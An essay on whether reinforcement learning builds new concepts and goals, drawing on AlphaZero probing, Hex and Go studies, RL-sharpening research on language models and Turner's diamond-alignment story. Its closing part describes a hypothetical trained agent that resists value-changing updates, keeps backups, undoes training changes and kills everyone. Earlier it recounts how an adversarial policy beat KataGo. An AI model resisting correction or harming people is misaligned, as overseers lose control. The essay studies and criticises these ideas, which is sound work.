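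The network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, also looks ahead without a separate search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although this depends heavily on the position. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences for certain moves can override the look-ahead. In those cases, the network resembles the sorter that logs magnets but still picks red objects.

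### Teaching grandmasters new concepts

Probes can find only concepts that someone thought to test. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people might not have. They began with positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. For each one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with worse lines that it had considered. They then looked for a direction $v$ in the network's internal activity such that

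$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\;\ge\;v\cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ is the activity for the chosen line and $z_t^{-}$ the activity for a worse one. Among the directions that met this condition, they took the one with the smallest total weight. Such a direction might represent whatever the chosen line was trying to achieve.

The researchers kept a candidate concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero lacked it and could learn it from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns in human games could account for them too well. At these rates, about 175 out of 10,000 candidates would pass both filters. The second filter compares samples of games, so it can't prove that no human has ever had the idea.

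Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
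| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where a black pawn can drive it away. This seems to waste time, but the pawn's advance weakens Black's king, and White can later give up its queen and still stand better. If the pawn hadn't moved, the sacrifice would lose. One grandmaster called a plan from another puzzle on the same concept "not natural".

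The study had only four participants and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Some of the improvement may have come from easier puzzles, or from learning to look for strange moves in general. Still, the study is reasonable evidence that reward produced some useful concepts that even the best players lacked. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), adds some evidence that the directions this method finds affect play. When the researchers strengthened directions for known strategic themes inside the network, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on those themes.

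### Useless moves in Hex

The same training can leave surprising gaps. In the board game Hex, two players take turns filling six-sided cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Good players know patterns that guarantee a connection. In a bridge, for example, two pieces have two empty cells between them, so if the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other. Good players also recognise dead cells, which can't affect the result no matter who fills them.

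Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, tested an AlphaZero-style Hex program on connection patterns and on useless cells, such as dead cells, using 100 boards for each concept. On the connection boards, the program had to respond correctly or lose the game, and by the end of training it could use all the patterns to win. On the useless-cell boards, it only had to avoid filling those cells for the rest of the game, and it failed 25% of the time. Probes also had more trouble finding the useless-cell concepts in the network.

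Filling a dead cell wastes a turn, which can matter in a close game but not once the result is certain. Some of the failures may therefore have been harmless. If so, they fit the training well, because a program rewarded only for winning gets the same reward for any two moves that both win.

Lovering and colleagues also found that the program's play on these tests began to improve before probes could detect the concepts any better. The search apparently found good moves first, and training the network to copy the search then built the concepts into it.

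### Circular groups in Go

A much more serious gap appeared in Go, where players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat KataGo. This adversary lost to human amateurs but won 97% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be far better than any human. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

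KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games, or 1 in 1,250, from positions in which the attack was under way. The resulting network won all 50 test games against the original adversary while searching only 32 positions per move. But the researchers could train the adversary further against the improved network, and it began winning again with slightly different rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the contest with later networks:

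| KataGo network | Trained on ring positions? | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Yes | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Yes | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Yes | 65,536 | 56% |

The adversary was different in each row, so the numbers don't show a steady trend. Tseng and colleagues also trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. The final KataGo network was good at beating the adversaries it had met, but a new adversary trained with less than 5% as much computing power beat it 81% of the time. That adversary won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, so the training provided some protection. Replacing KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer didn't remove the weakness either.

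Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent circular shapes, which amateurs easily learn, but this may be too strong. Wang and colleagues had compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and the other with a gap in it. A few parts of the network responded very differently to the two positions, and training on ring positions changed the same parts. So the network distinguished the positions, but it may have lacked a feature that correctly tracked whether a ring was safe. KataGo's developer suggested that KataGo had learned a rule for judging small groups from nearby stones, and that the rule failed on larger groups.

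Self-play may explain why this rule survived. If both sides wrongly evaluate rings as safe, neither is likely to attack one, so the mistake rarely loses a game.

### When does reward build a distinction?

These cases suggest that training builds a distinction when drawing it changes the reward on positions the system actually meets. A small calculation shows why. Suppose the colour sorter has a camera that faintly registers duller paint, and that the magnets are always the duller objects. The machine picks the duller object with probability

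$$\sigma(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

where $\theta$ is a parameter that starts at 0, so at first the machine picks at random. Let $f$ be the fraction of pairs in which the choice matters, and $\Delta$ the extra reward for picking the magnet in those pairs. The average extra reward is $f\Delta\,\sigma(\theta)$. Training by gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to how much a small change would help, which here is

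$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,f\Delta\,\sigma(\theta)\Big|_{\theta=0}=\frac{f\Delta}{4}$$

If magnets matter in every pair and are worth 1 point, the push toward using dullness is 0.25. If they matter in only 1 pair out of 1,250, the push is 0.0002. Even a push that small can be sufficient with enough training, as KataGo's first repair suggests. If the choice never matters, or the two objects earn the same reward, the push is zero.

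The calculation assumes that the machine already has a faint signal for dullness. A real network has to build a feature over several layers, and a half-built version may not help at all. AlphaZero's training also rewards accurate predictions of who will win, so the network can build a feature that improves those predictions even if it doesn't help choose a move.

Even if a distinction affects reward often enough, training may not produce the concept people have in mind. KataGo needed to judge rings of every shape, but in its training games, a feature that worked only for the rings in those games earned as much reward as a general concept would have. This is probably why each repair worked against familiar attacks but failed against new ones.

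### Goals that training never rewarded

Suppose someone wants AlphaZero to capture as many queens as possible, a goal it was never rewarded for. Probes of the network can already detect very accurately whether it can capture its opponent's queen, because that usually matters for winning. An engineer could build the new goal from features the network already has. Reward for one goal therefore also creates the concepts needed for many others, especially goals about things that were useful for the first.

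Other goals would get no such help. For example, the owner of a chess program that sees a real board through a camera might want the carved knights to face left. The direction a knight faces never affects the result, so training for wins wouldn't push the network to develop a feature for it. The network might retain some information about the direction from the images by accident, but nothing would make that information reliable. As with the duller magnets, a new reward could probably teach the network the distinction.

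A reward can also be too rare for an agent to find. If an agent has to make 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time, acting at random succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. AlphaZero avoids this problem by playing against itself, so it wins some games even as a beginner. The adversary that beat KataGo started with random parameters and would have lost almost every game against the full-strength version, so Wang and colleagues trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones.

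A long period without reward can make it harder for a network to learn later. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) estimated how many independent directions an agent's features used, which indicates how easily the agent could learn to respond differently to different situations. The number was higher in the Atari game *Pong*, where points are frequent, than in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where they are rare. Some agents' features in *Montezuma's Revenge* collapsed until they barely distinguished between situations. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (2021) explains why this can happen. If an agent never receives a reward, the correct prediction of future reward is zero everywhere, and training can reach that prediction by shrinking all the features toward zero.

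In a version of *Pong* with rarer rewards, one agent's features collapsed, and it began to make progress only after they recovered. Lyle and colleagues caution that having many independent features isn't enough, because an agent still has to find the reward and learn which actions led to it.

Designers can reduce these problems by giving the network something else to learn. Lyle and colleagues found that predicting randomly generated rewards kept the features more varied and improved performance in *Montezuma's Revenge*, although it could hurt performance in games with frequent rewards. KataGo learns to predict its opponent's next move and who will own each point on the board. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) trained teams of agents to reconstruct their observations from their learned concepts, and gave them extra reward for reaching situations that those concepts predicted badly. Such training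 can create features that reward for the main task would not. For example, a chess program that had to reconstruct its camera images would need to represent which way the knights face, even though this doesn't affect the game.

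## Can a trained language model gain the concepts for a new goal?

A language model has already learned a great many concepts from human writing before anyone trains it for a new goal, whereas AlphaZero had to build its chess concepts from scratch. If the model still does badly at the new goal, it could be missing a skill, a concept or the goal itself.

For the colour sorter, alternating red and blue objects would be a new skill, since it would only need to combine colour and position in a new way. Detecting dull paint would be a new concept, and choosing magnets regardless of colour would be a new goal. Most research on language models measures test scores, and a higher score often doesn't show which of these a system has gained.

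### Counting the problems a model can solve

Developers now train many language models further with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its old ones more reliably. The usual evidence is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

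$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

and a model's score on a test is the average over all the problems.

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model (the model before this training) solves each of them 10% of the time. After training, the model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 10% to 45%, but its pass@k can't go above 50% however many attempts it makes. The base model's pass@k exceeds 50% at seven attempts and keeps rising toward 100%, so it overtakes the trained model's.

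Yue and colleagues found crossings like this in 2025. On two maths tests, only 0–1% of problems were solved by the trained model but not by the base model in up to 1,024 attempts, according to *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026). Many researchers call this sharpening because they think training makes some of the base model's existing solutions more likely and others less likely, but adds no new ones.

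Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a crossing with Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on 120 problems from AIME, a US maths competition for high school students:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning | Base model with borrowed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
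| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

In the last column, the base model wrote the answer, but the trained model's top choice for the next word (or piece of a word) replaced the base model's wherever the two differed. This happened at only about 4% of positions but recovered 90.5% of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy in the main experiment. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered 35%. The base model could evidently write most of a better answer itself once it was given a few of the words. But those words were selected using the trained model's own features, so this doesn't show that the base model had everything it needed.

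High pass@k scores can also include lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time.

Tasks for AI agents should be harder to solve by luck, and base models were probably trained on much less text about using software tools than about maths. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Zeng et al., 2026) compared 14 open base models with the finished versions that their developers released. On a simulated shopping site, the finished version of Gemma 4 31B solved 26% of tasks every time, while the base version solved none every time. But the finished version solved only 56% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, compared with about 88% for the base version.

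This comparison somewhat favours the base models, which had a special prompt and looser rules for reading their tool calls. Oh and colleagues also turned off the finished models' extended reasoning in the main tests. The developers haven't fully disclosed how they trained these models, so reinforcement learning may not have caused the whole loss.

### New skills from old ones

A model may sometimes get each step of a problem right and still almost never solve the whole problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem with five steps, each of which the model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model's chance of solving the whole problem is $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 70%, that chance rises to about 17%.

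Wang and colleagues trained models on single operations in four made-up algebraic systems, then gave them problems that required two to five operations. The models began to solve problems they had failed before, and their accuracy on each problem correlated strongly with their accuracy on the operations it required (0.69 to 0.96). Wang and colleagues count this as a new ability, even though training may have added no new knowledge.

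Whether a trained model is just a sharper version of the untrained one depends partly on how many attempts are allowed. In a five-step example, the untrained model would have a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and a 91% chance in 1,000. With twenty steps, it would succeed about once in 29 billion attempts, while a model that got each step right 90% of the time would succeed in 12% of attempts. The second model could still technically be called a sharper version of the first, but no practical number of attempts would be likely to produce the solution from the first.

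Other experiments train models on combinations directly. Yuan and colleagues first taught a model separate functions, such as $f$ and $g$, then found that reinforcement learning could teach it to compute $f(g(x))$, which it had never practised. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on maths problems joined in pairs and tested them on chains of three. A model with four billion parameters scored 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the scores were 78% and 58%.

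Knowing the parts isn't always enough. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that small models which could carry out every step reliably sometimes failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples of the combination fixed this. The reason lies in how this type of training usually works. The model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and training makes attempt $i$ more or less likely according to

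$$A_i=r_i-\bar r$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it didn't, and $\bar r$ is the group's average. If one attempt in four succeeds, it gets 0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. If all four fail, every $A_i$ is zero, so the model learns nothing from that group.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how often success has to occur for reinforcement learning to work. They trained very small language models on text games in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes only a hammer works. After the key has failed twice, the hammer is the better choice. When the models' original training games showed this switch in at most 1 of 232 such decisions, none of 90 reinforcement learning runs learned it, and training made the switch even less likely. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs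 learned it. About half of all runs learned the switch when the expected number of groups containing a successful switch was around 35.

If a solution works once in 1,000 attempts and each group has 16 attempts, it would take about 2,200 groups to get 35 successful ones. This threshold may be quite different in larger models, and it shifted when Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues changed the training recipe. But if the success rate is zero, no amount of this training will help. In runs where the model learned to switch tools, it usually did so for all nine of the game's rules, including one for which it had never tried the alternative tool during training. The model gained a general new skill in these runs, but it already had the concepts of a failed attempt and another tool.

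### Where the dispute stands

Studies from October 2026 suggest that sharpening is the more common result but not the only one. Yang compared 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the models they started from. He divided each improvement in single-attempt accuracy into three parts: finishing within the length limit, answering correctly more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had finished but got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of maths and physics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models seemed to solve, just 5 held up when the starting models had more attempts or someone checked the solutions.

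Yang also looked for the steps that made the trained models' answers right. In one check, all 26 such steps appeared somewhere in the starting model's other attempts. But these starting models had already learned from stronger models' worked solutions, so reinforcement learning may have had less to add.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report more mixed results in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B on 48,000 maths problems. After training, the model solved fewer problems on most maths tests when given 1,024 attempts at each problem. On BoxNet, a different kind of reasoning task that the base model rarely solved, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%, and single-attempt accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9%.

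The trained model used fewer methods per question than the base model, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving it. A method's absence from the 16 base answers is only weak evidence that it is new, because a method the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time. The base model used binary search on another question, so it already had the concept.

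*AuXSpec* (2026) also found expansion when it trained a model with 27 billion parameters to write formal specifications of what programs should do. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 96.3% of the test problems in up to 256 attempts, compared with 85.7% before. It solved 33 problems that the earlier version never did, and failed on only one that the earlier version had solved. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) suggests that expansion is more likely when the base model does poorly at the task, which fits both this case and BoxNet.

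Qu's explanation seems the most plausible. Reinforcement learning amplifies complete solutions the model already produces, and can teach new combinations of skills if they occasionally succeed. If the model lacks a skill the solution requires, it may need other training first. None of these studies shows that a model gained a distinction it couldn't draw before, because they count solved problems and compare written solutions. Finding a new concept would require looking for it inside the model before and after training, as researchers did with AlphaZero.

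### A new word for a frozen model

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and gives it a new word. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines have different concepts, and propose inventing words for the ones that don't match. They use the term "neologism learning" for their technique of teaching a model such a word.

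A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before doing anything else with it. In neologism learning, researchers add one new embedding $e$ and freeze everything else. They then look for

$$\min_e\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(x_e,\,y^{+},\,y^{-})\big]$$

where $x_e$ is a prompt containing the new word, $y^{+}$ is an answer that shows the intended concept, and $y^{-}$ is an ordinary answer. The loss $L$ is lower when the model favours $y^{+}$.

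Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught new words to Gemma 3 4B using 2,100 examples for each concept. On new questions, they asked for an answer of the kind the word stood for and measured how far the model moved from its normal behaviour toward the training examples:

| What the word stood for | Normal answers | Training examples | Share of the gap closed |
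|---|---|---|---|
| A single sentence | 42.9 sentences | 1.2 sentences | 98% |
| A long answer | 778 words | 1,512 words | 36% |
| Flattery | 1.6 out of 10 | 8.5 out of 10 | 103% |
| A wrong answer | 1.3 out of 10 | 7.6 out of 10 | 103% |

They also asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers. It suggested "lack", which seemed unrelated to short answers. But when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", without using the new word, the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. A "lack" recipe for tiramisu was "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." "Lack" also shortened answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been taught the new word, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

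An ordinary English word already produced about 65% of the change that the training examples showed. The new embedding evidently triggered something the model could already do. This is expected, since the method doesn't change any of the parameters that process the embedding. In principle, an unusual embedding could produce a response that no ordinary word does, but it would still use features the model learned in earlier training.

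Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found more evidence that these words draw on concepts the model already has. They taught Mistral 7B one word for short answers and another for answers suited to children, training only 4,096 numbers per word. The short-answer word closed 95.5% of the gap and the children's word closed 69.2%. Plain English instructions closed 94.8% and 85.7%, so the model already understood both ideas. It could also combine the children's word with words it already knew. Negating the new word with "not" produced a more technical explanation, and adding "anti-" produced an even more technical one.

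New words may be more useful for concepts that people can't easily describe. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a new word for Gemma to stand for answers that a stronger Gemini model would give a higher probability. They could control this probability with the new word, whereas giving Gemma a few examples generally failed. Even here, Gemma must already have been able to produce such answers.

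A new word can therefore point to a concept that a model already has. The word alone doesn't make the model pursue anything, because the model behaves as before whenever the word is absent. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also trains the numbers that let the model write the new word, but keeps the original model frozen while the word acquires its meaning. A word for "magnetic" wouldn't help the colour sorter unless its processing could already distinguish magnets from other objects.

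### Learning within a prompt

A prompt can change how a model represents familiar things without changing its parameters. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), researchers placed words such as "apple" and "bird" at random on a grid and gave a model sequences that moved between neighbouring words. With enough examples, the model's internal representations suddenly rearranged to match the grid. Two words with unrelated meanings could end up close together just because they were neighbours on the grid.

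This is the clearest evidence that a frozen model can form a new arrangement of its concepts while in use, but it is less clear whether the model can do much with it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that open models had trouble using new meanings from a prompt to predict the next word or do a simple task, even when their internal activity encoded those meanings. The best closed models tested weren't reliable at the task either.

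*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results. After seeing a few examples of naming a concept from its description, models formed organised internal representations. Altering these representations changed the models' answers, so the models were using them. But the models could draw on what they already knew about the concepts, so the examples mainly had to show what kind of answer to give. Prompts may be better at organising concepts a model already knows than at teaching it unfamiliar ones.

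A simple definition can strongly affect a model's output without adding a concept. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), the prompt defined "letter" as "mouse". The probability that the model would finish a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray with "letter" rose from 0% to 59%. The model still needed its old concept of a mouse to use the new label in the right place.

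Representations can also change in ways that make them harder to read. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model may represent a claim as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end. Representations of general information mostly stayed the same, but changing activity along the same direction could have very different effects at different points in the conversation. A goal attached to a concept located at the start might therefore mean something else later. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) found that the changes also depend on the type of context, with one consistent kind of reorganisation in ordinary text and grid tasks but not in tasks that a model learns from a few examples.

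A prompt can also state a goal, so during a conversation it might supply both a new category and an instruction to pursue it. A model with frozen weights loses both once the prompt is gone. It could save the prompt's examples in notes and reread them later, but it would have to rebuild the category from them each time.

### What the new mathematical proofs add

Most of these experiments used open models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters, and the chest-and-key models had fewer than 100 million. The leading models of late 2026 can do far more. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with major consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. McBurnett (2026) writes in *After the heroes* that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and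 that no human had read all of it.

No model could have copied this proof from its training data, since nobody had written it. Leading models can therefore put together solutions that are new to everyone, so the small gains in Yang's study don't show a limit on what AI can achieve. The proof doesn't settle the dispute about reinforcement learning, however, because finding out what that training contributed would require giving the base model the same problem, tools and number of attempts.

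The proof is also little evidence about goals outside a system's concepts. Mathematicians have been able to state the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century, and Claude must have encountered every term in it many times. The difficulty was in proving it, and even the strong orthogonality thesis allows that a goal can be hard to achieve.

According to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Claude's proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. Zador sorted the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof drew on 12, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. This suggests an extraordinary skill at combining existing ideas. But Zador isn't a mathematician, and he sorted the steps automatically, using the names of files and results.

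A proof that people don't yet fully understand could still contain new ideas. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said soon after the announcement that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people insight and that these AI proofs don't. Their complaint is about what people understand, so it doesn't settle what the model represented while it was working.

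Researchers could look for new concepts among the definitions that Claude introduced and then used repeatedly. Every definition in Lean builds on earlier ones, so even a new one is a combination of existing terms. But a combination can become a concept if the model recognises it reliably and uses it elsewhere. To check this, researchers would have to examine the model's internals and test it on other problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have already worked through an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, so that proof may be easier to start with.

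## Could training produce an agent that values diamonds?

A model trained on human writing and pictures probably has a concept of diamonds before anyone rewards it. If training could make that concept guide its choices, nobody would have to write a definition of diamond, which the designers of the unbounded diamond maximizer had to do. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) describes step by step how this might happen. He doesn't expect AI to develop exactly this way, and made up many of the details so that people could criticise a definite plan.

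Turner wants an agent that makes a lot of diamonds, and he doesn't mind if it pursues other things too. He thinks it would be "extremely hard and anti-natural" to produce an agent that ends up maximizing only diamonds.

### Values that depend on context

The plan relies on shard theory, an account of how values form that Turner helped develop. A shard is an influence on choice that switches on in particular contexts, such as a desire for pretzels that someone feels only when near a bag of them. According to LessWrong's entry on *shard theory*, when a shard leads to reward, training strengthens the circuits behind it, so it becomes more likely to switch on in similar situations.

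On this view, reward shapes an agent's values, but the agent need not value reward itself. A child who enjoys a pretzel may come to want pretzels without wanting activity in her brain's reward circuits. What she comes to want depends on which concepts were active when the reward arrived. These could be pretzels, salty food or her grandmother's kitchen.

### Turner's training story

A large model first learns to predict many kinds of data, which include more diamonds than usual. The model then learns to control a robot by imitating people in simulations, some of whom walk up to diamonds because they want them. At this point it can recognise diamonds and move around, but nobody has rewarded it.

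In Turner's imagined scenario, trainers reward a robot for approaching a diamond. The robot's "diamond" concept is active when the reward arrives, but so are "gem", "shiny" and "object". To separate them, the trainers swap in a sapphire, a white shiny object or five chairs, and penalise the robot for approaching those. Turner imagines 50 to 1,000 such trials.

The formula used earlier for the dull magnets shows why the swaps matter. Let the robot approach with probability $\sigma(\theta)$, where $\theta$ adds up one weight for each concept present in the scene. All the weights start at zero, and approaching earns $+1$ for a diamond and $-1$ for anything else. The initial push on a concept's weight is then a quarter of the reward, averaged over all scenes, with scenes that lack the concept counting as zero:

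| Concept | Diamond scenes only | Diamond, sapphire, shiny object and chairs equally often |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Gem | 0.25 | 0 |
| Shiny | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Object | 0.25 | −0.13 |

Training on diamonds alone strengthens all four concepts equally, while training with the swaps strengthens only "diamond". The calculation assumes, as Turner does, that the model already has each concept as a clean feature.

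The resulting shard steers the robot toward typical diamonds. It doesn't determine whether carbon-14 diamonds count, but Turner thinks the robot doesn't need an exact definition, since some people come to value diamonds without one.

The agent then moves from walking to a diamond to harder tasks, such as winning simulated chess games and solving difficult mazes. Each task ends with a diamond and a reward. Turner expects the diamond shard to grow most because diamonds are present for every reward, while skill at chess helps with only some. Trainers also offer the agent a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five, and reward only the gamble. This teaches it to prefer more diamonds on average.

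Meanwhile, the model keeps learning about the world and may form stranger concepts that could replace "diamond". Turner argues that once a concept already earns the reward, training does little to strengthen a new one. In the formula, the amount by which training strengthens any concept is proportional to $\sigma(1-\sigma)$. This is 0.25 when the robot approaches half the time but only about 0.01 when it approaches 99% of the time, so a concept that forms late is strengthened about a twenty-fifth as much.

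Eventually the agent understands that training changes what it values. If it predicts that an update would make it care less about diamonds, it also predicts fewer diamonds, which gives it a reason to prevent the update. It could test changes on a copy of itself, keep backups and undo changes that went wrong.

By then it has other shards too, for power, for winning games and, more weakly, for reward and human approval. These can conflict. For example, the agent might stop to look at a nearby diamond and miss a chance to acquire 100 others, when it could have acquired those first and looked afterwards. Turner expects the agent to remove such conflicts by settling on one stable set of preferences, in which diamonds have the largest share. In the story, the agent also kills everyone, which Turner allows because he is only testing whether people can choose what an AI values.

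### Soares's objections

Nate Soares, who helped define the ontology identification problem, thought the plan would probably fail. He argued that a robot trained only on diamonds would never learn to think, and that rewarding it for tasks that required thought would also give it other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner replied that his tasks do require thought and still end in diamonds. He agreed that other shards would form and that the method would need a lot of data.

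Soares also expected reward to attach to things near the target, such as glitter, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to diamonds. Turner asked why these would replace the diamond shard when they could exist alongside it. But he granted that the right shard might fail to form, and called this one of the main ways he expected the story to go wrong. He thought fairly simple changes to training would probably prevent it.

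Even if the agent did value diamonds, Soares thought reflection might change that. For example, many people couldn't kill a hundred thousand people one by one but could kill them with a nuclear bomb. On reflection, they might decide to care about distant victims as much as nearby ones, or to care less about nearby ones. The strength of their feelings doesn't determine which they choose. Turner answered that an agent that chooses mainly by how many diamonds result would reject any new preferences that led to few diamonds.

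That reply works only if the diamond shard is active while the agent reflects. Turner accepts that a shard has to influence reflection to survive it, however strong the shard is in other situations. Another participant in the debate suggested that shards for seeking power or doing science would have an advantage because they would be closely tied to planning. When planning, an agent might treat an urge to eat ice cream on sight as a quirk to work around, and it could come to treat an urge to approach diamonds the same way.

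Soares's last complaint was that Turner had changed the problem. The original challenge was to aim a system reliably at one simple thing, even with unlimited computing power, and building a robot that makes some diamonds reveals little about how to do that. Turner thinks the original challenge was badly chosen. He compares his plan to deep learning for vision, where a training recipe was useful even though nobody knew in advance how the finished network would work. Both points seem right, but they concern different achievements. Turner's version is the relevant one for whether trained competence can serve a chosen goal.

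### Fake diamonds and mistaken rewards

John Wentworth made a more specific objection in the comments on Turner's story. He argued that trainers make mistakes, and that the dangerous mistakes reward the agent for something it shouldn't want, such as a convincing fake diamond.

Suppose the trainers reward the agent for approaching 100 stones, one of which is glass. In the calculation above, the total push toward "diamond" is proportional to 99, and the push toward "looks like a diamond" to 100. The two shards grow almost equally, which roughly fits Turner's view that a few mistakes only slightly weaken the intended value. Wentworth suspected the advantage would compound. If each mistake doubled the relative strength of the lookalike shard, ten mistakes would multiply it by about 1,000. He later said his argument didn't depend on that exponential rate.

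Turner replied that later rewards would often come from tasks where appearance mattered less, such as text games about collecting diamonds. He also doubted that an agent so early in training would learn how its trainers assign rewards. Wentworth answered that the agent only has to pick up a simple pattern in the trainers' errors. Wentworth seems right, and "good enough to fool most people" may be as natural a concept as "diamond". The two shards would favor the same actions until the agent could make glass more easily than diamonds.

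Wentworth also pointed out that the story never rewards making diamonds, so the agent might only want to be near existing ones, or might even dislike distant ones. He suggested rewarding it for the total amount of diamond. Turner agreed that trainers could add this, but he thought the agent would probably make diamonds anyway.

### Choices nobody knows how to make

Charlie Steiner (2023) argues in *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* that this kind of plan leaves out how to make its most important choices. Trainers have to decide which tasks to use and how quickly to make them harder. For example, a beginner who plays chess only against a top program, and gets a reward for each capture, will learn to trade pieces and still lose. The timing of reflection matters too, because an agent that starts protecting its values too early may lock in a crude goal, while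 one that starts too late may already have found unintended ways to get reward.

Turner had listed several of these as open research problems. He replied that values might form so reliably that most choices would work. Steiner asked how anyone would find that out beforehand. He thought researchers could start by studying how different sequences of tasks affect behaviour in simple environments, and some have since done so.

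### Is the concept there when reward arrives?

Turner's plan requires the model to have a diamond concept that reward can attach to. For ordinary diamonds, this seems the safest of his assumptions. As described earlier, researchers have since moved the directions for everyday words from one network to another and changed what the second network reported. But the plan may also need finer distinctions, such as between diamonds and good glass imitations, and composite concepts like "cause more diamonds to exist", which Wentworth noted the model would have to build from simpler parts.

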